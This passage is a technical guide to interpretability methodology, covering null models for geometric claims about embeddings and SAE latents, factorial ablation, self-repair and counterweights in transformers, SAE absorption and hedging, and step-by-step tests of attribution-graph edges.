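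A link between a latent's lobe and its direction could also have less interesting causes. How often a latent is active may affect both, and Li and colleagues found in a similar SAE that a direction's position relative to the main axes of the activations varies with this frequency. An SAE can also split one feature into several near-copies that point the same way and are active in the same documents. Code contains different tokens from English prose, so even a transformer with random weights might have a code lobe. To test these explanations, a researcher could permute the lobe labels only among latents of similar frequency, merge near-copies before grouping, and repeat the analysis on Gemma with randomised weights.

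The same study looked for parallelograms formed by words such as man, woman, king and queen. The first search found mostly noise. The parallelograms became much clearer after the researchers used LDA to remove directions unrelated to meaning, the most obvious of which tracked word length. But LDA is fitted using labels for which word pairs belong together, and in a space with 2,304 dimensions it could probably make arbitrary pairs look alike. The improvement is evidence of structure only if it extends to pairs that were not used to fit LDA.

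Using decoder directions can also mislead. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the direction that reads it. For example, the probe (1, 0) reads a value of 1 from the representation (1, 100), although their cosine is only 0.01. This can't happen if both vectors have lengths near one. A claim that two features are close or orthogonal should therefore specify whether it concerns the directions that represent them or the directions that read them.

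### What a null keeps

Shuffling labels cannot test a claim about the overall shape of a set of vectors, because it doesn't change the shape. Testing such a claim requires artificial points. *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry* (Quigley, 2026) compares several ways of making these points. The table lists these methods alongside the shuffle used by Park and colleagues.

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys |
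|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Number of points and dimensions | All other structure |
| Gaussian with matched covariance | Average position and the spread in every direction | Clusters and other structure beyond the covariance |
| Each coordinate permuted separately | The values on each coordinate | Relationships between coordinates |
| Retraining on shuffled text | Training procedure and word frequencies | The contexts in which words occur |
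| Shuffled word labels | Every vector, and the sizes and nesting of the word lists | Which word has which vector |

Quigley applied these nulls to GloVe and word2vec embeddings with 300 dimensions. One measure uses the distances between neighbouring words to estimate how many dimensions the data occupy locally. It gave 26 to 27 for the real embeddings and 61 to 71 for Gaussian points with the same covariance, so unequal spread across directions does not fully explain the low figure. When Quigley retrained models on shuffled text after training them on part of Wikipedia, at most 13 per cent of the gap between the real and Gaussian estimates remained. The low dimension therefore depends mostly on which words occur together.

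Two other measures performed worse. The first was Gromov hyperbolicity relative to the diameter. Earlier work had taken low values of this measure as a sign that data suit tree-like embeddings, but after Quigley scaled the word vectors to length one, its value was within two standard deviations of the covariance-matched null. The second was how much the neighbourhoods of adjacent words overlap. This overlap exceeded the covariance-matched null in every model trained on intact text, but one type of model showed 91 per cent of the same excess when trained on shuffled text.

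Quigley counts a difference as evidence if it is at least about three standard deviations in the predicted direction. With ten draws from a null, the Monte Carlo p-value can't fall below 1/11, so this rule relies on the estimated standard deviation. The rule also doesn't account for variation in the choice of words. Two samples from the same embedding differed by three null standard deviations, so Quigley treats differences below about seven null standard deviations as provisional.

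A null can also fail to keep what it is supposed to keep. Quigley checks this with the participation ratio,

P = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main axes. It is 3 if three axes share all the variance equally and 1 if a single axis has all of it. For word2vec, scaling the artificial points to length one shifted P by 13 standard deviations from the real value. The error happened to make the test stricter, but it could have gone the other way.

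### A procedure for geometric claims

The steps below use as an example the claim that a model represents "mammal" as a refinement of "animal", but they also apply to other concepts and to SAE latents.

1. Choose a measurement for which the claim and its absence predict different values. A cosine near zero is a poor choice, because unrelated directions have one too. The score of held-out mammals along m − a is better, since it should be clearly above that of other animals if the claim is true and about equal if it is false.
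2. Divide the words into three parts, one for estimating the parent, one for estimating the child and one for testing. Keep "dog", "dogs" and "Dog" in the same part, or the test words will not be new.
3. Shuffle which word has which vector and rerun the whole analysis, including the fitting. Swap vectors only between words of similar frequency and length, so that neither can explain the result. WordNet's concepts overlap, so a test of the whole hierarchy should shuffle the vocabulary once per run and use the average over all concepts as a single score.
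4. Replace the child with unrelated concepts of equal size. Random words from the whole vocabulary test whether the list matters at all, and random animals test whether mammals differ from any other group of animals.
5. If the claim is about shape or clustering, compare the vectors with artificial points that have the same covariance, and check that the covariance really matches.
6. Repeat the analysis on a randomised model. With random unembeddings, held-out mammals should score no higher than other animals, and if they do, the analysis is leaking information. A simple model such as word2vec, trained on similar text, shows how much of the geometry word statistics can produce.
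7. Report the result with and without whitening, as a raw difference as well as in standard deviations. If the pattern appears only after whitening, the claim should say so.

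## Testing whether features depend on or influence one another

To find out whether one feature depends on another, a researcher has to change the text or the network and measure the effect. The angle between the two features' directions doesn't show this.

### Four relationships between two features

Suppose a language model has a latent for French text and a latent for wine, and both are often active on the same passages. The two latents could be related in any of four ways.

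| Relationship | What it would mean here | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Active together | Both latents are active on the same passages more often than chance predicts | Count the shared passages, then count again after shuffling the passages for one latent |
| Correlated through the data | French passages in the collection often mention wine | Write equal numbers of passages for every combination of language and topic, and count again |
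| Interacting | Removing one latent affects the output more, or less, when the other is missing | Remove neither, each and both |
| One causing the other | Activity in the French latent raises activity in the wine latent | Change the French latent and measure the wine latent |

If the two latents are no longer active together on the balanced passages, the text collection explains their association. If they still are, both may respond to some third property, or one may cause the other to activate, and only an intervention can show which. Two latents can also interact without one causing the other. Latents of one SAE can't activate each other at the same token, because the SAE computes both from the same activation, but they can still interact because later layers take both as input.

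How a latent varies with a model's behaviour is a poor guide to what switching it off will do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) predicted how switching off a single latent would change a model's output, using four model-SAE pairs. Among ablations that had any effect, predictions from the gradient, which measures the output's response to a small change in the latent, had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, which reflect how latents vary with behaviour, had the right sign in only 17 to 35 per cent, worse than chance.

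### Two pathways to the same output

Removing one feature at a time can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is

Y = A OR B

When X is 1, ablating nodes by setting them to 0 gives these outputs:

| | B on | B off |
|---|---|---|
| **A on** | 1 | 1 |
| **A off** | 1 | 0 |

Removing either node changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both destroys the output. A factorial ablation, which tests every combination, detects this through the interaction:

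Y(both on) − Y(only A on) − Y(only B on) + Y(both off) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

A negative interaction means that the nodes overlap. If the output were the sum A + B, the interaction would be 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If it were A AND B, the interaction would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

A positive interaction can also come from a chain in which B copies A and Y copies B. Removing either node turns off the output, so the interaction is +1, the same as for AND. To tell the two apart, the experimenter can remove A and force B to stay on. This restores the output in the chain, where B is Y's only input, but not in the AND network.

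The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. If two features each add 2 to the log odds of an answer that starts at even odds, they don't interact on the log-odds scale. The answer's probability is 0.98 with both features, 0.88 with only one and 0.50 with neither, so the interaction on the probability scale is −0.28. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before the experiment.

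Circuit faithfulness can't determine which nodes belong in the circuit, because {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly when everything else is ablated. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse. It rejects {A, B}, the only complete circuit, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B} that no rule treating A and B alike can break.

Setting one node at a time to a chosen value does reveal which circuit is correct. When X is 0, both nodes are off, and forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1. The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves only {A, B}. If X is 1 half the time and a tenth of the queries force A to 1, {B} has an average error of at least 0.05, up from zero. The method works because the other pathway is off and can't mask the effect. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which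 inputs leave the other pathways off.

### Self-repair in language models

Real networks contain similar backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured two effects on the score of the model's top answer. The direct effect is the change when all other layers keep their original outputs. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers.

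For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct one, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer after the ablation. Late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lower the score of the top answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so removing a layer with a direct effect of 10 points would lower the answer's score by only about 3.

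This model learned such backups even though it was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and had been one proposed cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks parts of a network, which would make backups useful, but they did not test this.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much backup heads matter in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where three attention heads do much of the copying of the right name. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing the three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, but removing them together with eight backup heads lowers it by 1.30. That is almost twice 0.67, the sum of the effects of removing each of the eleven heads alone.

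Testing every combination of eleven heads would take 2,048 conditions. Researchers can test fewer by first removing the three main heads, then looking for heads whose removal has a larger effect than it did in the intact model.

The same group of components can contain both overlap and chains. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) removed early MLP layers from GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. Removing layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and removing layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, so the two layers overlap. For layers 1 and 3, removing both lowered the score by less than the sum, as expected if layer 1 acts partly through layer 3. A pair can have both relationships at once, and they may cancel out, so two components can be related even when the effect of removing both is close to the sum of their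 separate effects.

Researchers can also misread the sign of an interaction. Removing one input of an AND gate switches it off and removing another adds nothing, so the joint effect of removing several inputs is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Backups like those in the OR network would make the joint effect larger than the sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) interprets the signs the other way. It ablated three features at a time in a model trained on biological data from single cells, and the joint effect was smaller than the sum in 94.1 per cent of 5,000 measurements and larger in only 0.14 per cent. The paper concludes from this that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates that require several features at once.

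### Opposition that looks like repair

A later layer can reduce the measured effect of an ablation without taking over the removed component's function. Suppose an attention head adds 10 points to the right answer's score, and a later layer always subtracts 40 per cent of whatever the head adds, leaving a net gain of 6 points. If an experimenter removes the head, the subtraction disappears as well, so the score falls by 6 points instead of 10. The later layer seems to have compensated for the other 4 points, but it has only stopped subtracting them.

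Such opposition is common in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions were random, a cosine of −0.1 would be six standard deviations from zero. A typical case was still about three standard deviations from zero against a stricter baseline, which paired each layer's real outputs at random. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

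*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair is of this kind. In the IOI task, all seven heads that followed the paper's proposed rule were counterweights that already opposed other heads in the intact model. But counterweights can't explain the backup heads described above, because removing a counterweight would not lower the score further.

Changing the size of the intervention helps to distinguish a counterweight from a backup. If the experimenter doubles the head's contribution to 20 points, a counterweight subtracts 8, but a backup that responds only to a missing head does nothing. Size also matters in ordinary ablations, because setting a component to zero and setting it to its average are changes of different sizes, and either may take it outside its normal range. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that the drops in accuracy from the two kinds of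 ablation were closely correlated (0.90 to 0.97). But Shi and colleagues' damage scores for circuits depended on the kind of ablation, so trying both is safer.

### Separating concepts that occur together

An SAE trained on text in which two concepts usually appear together may fail to separate them. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this with sentences from an artificial grammar, each labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The researchers kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed and varied only how strongly two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the text used to train SAEs and probes. They then tested the SAEs and probes on sentences without this correlation.

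The main observational measure was the correlation between each concept and the latent that tracked it best. Probes did clearly better than SAEs, as expected, since they are trained on the labels. Most methods got worse once the correlation in the training text exceeded 0.5. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a probe typically needed at least ten of them to perform close to its best.

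These results suggest that changing one of the latents should affect only one concept. To check, Mueller and colleagues chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on each concept and set it to five times its highest normal value. Probes on the model's final layer measured how the log odds of every concept changed. The selectivity score was

selectivity = |change in the target concept| / sum of |changes in unrelated concepts|

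For ordinary SAEs, the average selectivity was 0.30 on Pythia and 0.25 on Gemma. The grammar has eleven concept values, and seven to nine of them are unrelated to any given target, so equal effects on everything would give a score between 0.11 and 0.14. The target therefore changed only about two to three times as much as a typical unrelated concept. The scores were the same whether the correlation in the SAE's training text was 0.1 or 0.9, so that correlation does not explain the side effects. Some of the side effects may come from the size of the intervention, and an experimenter could check this by pushing random latents equally hard.

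Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.93 and 1.00), so the latents hardly interacted. However, each one also disturbed concepts it wasn't supposed to affect. A lack of interaction lets a researcher predict the result of a combination, but it doesn't mean that each latent controls only one concept. RAVEL's Iso score measures side effects of this kind.

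A high R² can also hide a small interaction if the separate effects are large. Measuring the interaction directly requires its own null distribution, as *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found with small networks trained on artificial languages. When the language contained no interaction between two factors, the measured interaction was tiny, but its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in 45 per cent of runs instead of the expected 5 per cent.

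### How SAEs distort relationships

SAEs can also create relationships between features, or hide them through absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a Gemma Scope SAE in which latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It is active on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Another latent, 1085, is active on "short" and its variants.

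On the word "short", latent 1085 partly replaced latent 6510 in representing "starts with S". Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant.

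The SAE's training objective favors this arrangement. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present with strength 1. Representing them with separate latents takes two active latents with a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing midway between the two directions reconstructs the activation equally well with a strength of √2, about 1.41. Because "short" never appears without "starts with S", the combined latent can represent both whenever "short" appears. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested.

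Absorption can reverse the apparent relationship between two features. Suppose 100 words in a list of 1,000 start with S, and five of those are "short". Latents that matched the two features exactly would have a phi coefficient of 0.21. After absorption, the two latents are never active together, and phi is −0.02. A researcher might conclude that the features exclude each other, even though "short" always starts with S.

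Hedging creates relationships that don't exist. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together to reduce its reconstruction error. In their simplest example, an SAE has one latent for two perpendicular features. Feature 1 is present in a quarter of the inputs, and feature 2 appears in a fifth of those inputs and nowhere else. Ideally the latent would represent feature 1 alone. But if we leave out the SAE's constant terms, the direction with the least squared error is the main eigenvector of

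[ 0.25  0.05 ]
[ 0.05  0.05 ]

where the diagonal holds the frequency of each feature and the other entries hold the frequency of both together. This eigenvector contains about 0.24 units of feature 2 for each unit of feature 1, close to the ratio of a quarter that the trained SAE learned. If the features tend to avoid each other, the latent instead contains a negative amount of feature 2.

To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training. They also continued training the original SAE on the same text, so that extra training could not explain any difference between the two SAEs. The new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. Among the existing latents, the one that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. It had apparently contained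 some of the stylesheet feature, so steering with it would have affected both features.

Widening an SAE makes absorption worse and narrowing it makes hedging worse, so changing the width does not solve both problems. Even an SAE with 65,536 latents showed some hedging. A researcher who finds a relationship between two latents should therefore check whether it also holds in SAEs of other widths, and between probes trained separately for the two concepts.

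### Matched random controls for groups of features

Claims about many features at once often come from attribution graphs. An attribution graph maps which latents influenced which others on a single prompt, and how strongly. Birardi and Paulo (2026) built such graphs for Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE and breaks down the computations of the MLP layers.

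The graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" had 1,182 latents. To make it readable, Birardi and Paulo ran the latents on a few related prompts and grouped those that behaved alike under labels such as "Texas" and "Say (Austin)". They tested the labels by trying to swap one answer for another. For instance, to turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppressed the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplified those for Minnesota and its capital. They counted the swap as a success if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer.

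Each swap had three matched random controls. Each control set had the same number of latents in each layer as the labelled groups, but came from outside every group that matched a concept in the task. The researchers tried several combinations of the labelled groups and searched for the best strength, and they allowed the same choices for the random sets.

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups succeed (%) | Random sets succeed (%) |
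|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Author of the book in which a character appears | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

Labelled groups did far better in all four domains, though they failed on most paintings and more than half of the products. The 90 pairs for paintings involve only ten paintings, so the pairs are not independent. A confidence interval should be computed by resampling paintings rather than pairs.

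A baseline with the same number of latents in the same layers can still differ in how important those latents are, so Birardi and Paulo added a second baseline. It took the most influential latents in the graph until their total influence equalled that of the labelled groups. The labelled groups also did better than this baseline in every domain. In a separate test with Dallas as the target, automatically labelled groups succeeded for 40 of 49 states, groups labelled by people for 38, the most influential latents for at most 6, and random sets for none.

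In three of the four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did. Almost any disturbance can make an answer less likely, so producing a specific new answer is a much better test than suppressing the original one.

The random sets contained no latents from the labelled groups, so the labelled groups could outperform them even if some latents were mislabelled. Exchanging latents between labelled groups within the same layer would test the labels. The swaps are also weak evidence about the connections in the graph, because an experimenter who amplifies the groups for a state and its capital together can't tell whether the state group acts through the capital group.

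### Testing an edge between two features

An edge in an attribution graph is a prediction that changing one latent will change another. To check these predictions, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) added a vector of length one along the source latent's direction and measured the change in the target latent's value before its activation threshold was applied. It tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, on 300 conversations. The direction of the change matched the prediction almost every time, and stronger edges tended to have larger effects. But testing only the strongest edges gives no information about connections the graph missed.

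Predictions can also fail when an intervention changes which latents are active. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) describes this problem in TopK SAEs. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring latents, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. Raising the third score by 0.2, to 3.1, switches that latent on and the second one off. A standard attribution graph treats the set of active latents as fixed, so it predicts neither change. A graph that allowed for such switches predicted the latents more accurately but was worse at predicting the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Researchers therefore need to measure effects on latents and behaviour separately.

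The following steps test a single edge, using the claim that a "Texas" latent drives a later "Austin" latent as an example.

1. State the edge in advance, including the layers, the tokens, the prompts and the expected direction of the effect. The source has to come before the target in the network's computation.
2. Check both latents for absorption and hedging. If the "Texas" latent is silent on some prompts about Texas, find out which latent is active instead and include it in the test.
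3. Remove the source where it is active, and add it where it is not. In the OR network, only switching a node on revealed its effect. Use values that occur on real prompts, and try several sizes, because a counterweight and a backup respond differently to an increase.
4. Measure the target before its threshold or TopK selection as well as after it. Otherwise a real effect may go unnoticed because the target stays off.
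5. Repeat the intervention with matched control latents from the source's layer that are unrelated to Texas. If "Texas" has a strength of 8 and a direction of length one, removing it moves the activation by 8. Removing a control latent with a strength of 2 moves the activation by only 2, so a smaller effect would be no surprise. Choose controls with similar strengths, since stretching a weak latent to 8 may take it outside its normal range. Use at least 19 controls, and more for several edges.
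6. Measure off-target effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares the change in the target with the average change in every other feature, for both removing and adding a feature. In a large SAE most latents are inactive, which makes that average very small, so compare the target with other latents that are active on the same prompt. If "Houston" falls as much as "Austin" when the experimenter removes "Texas", the source affects Texan cities in general.
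7. Separate direct from indirect effects. Repeat the intervention while holding the latents in between at their original values. If the effect on "Austin" disappears, "Texas" acts through one or more of them.
8. If removing the source has little effect, look for backups before rejecting the edge. Remove the source and a suspected backup separately and together, and compare the interaction with that of matched random pairs.
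9. Repeat the test with an SAE trained from another seed. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* reports that a graph loses much of its content when transferred to another seed's SAE, mostly through latents just below the selection threshold. If the edge disappears but a probe for Texas still affects a probe for Austin, the model may well have the connection anyway.
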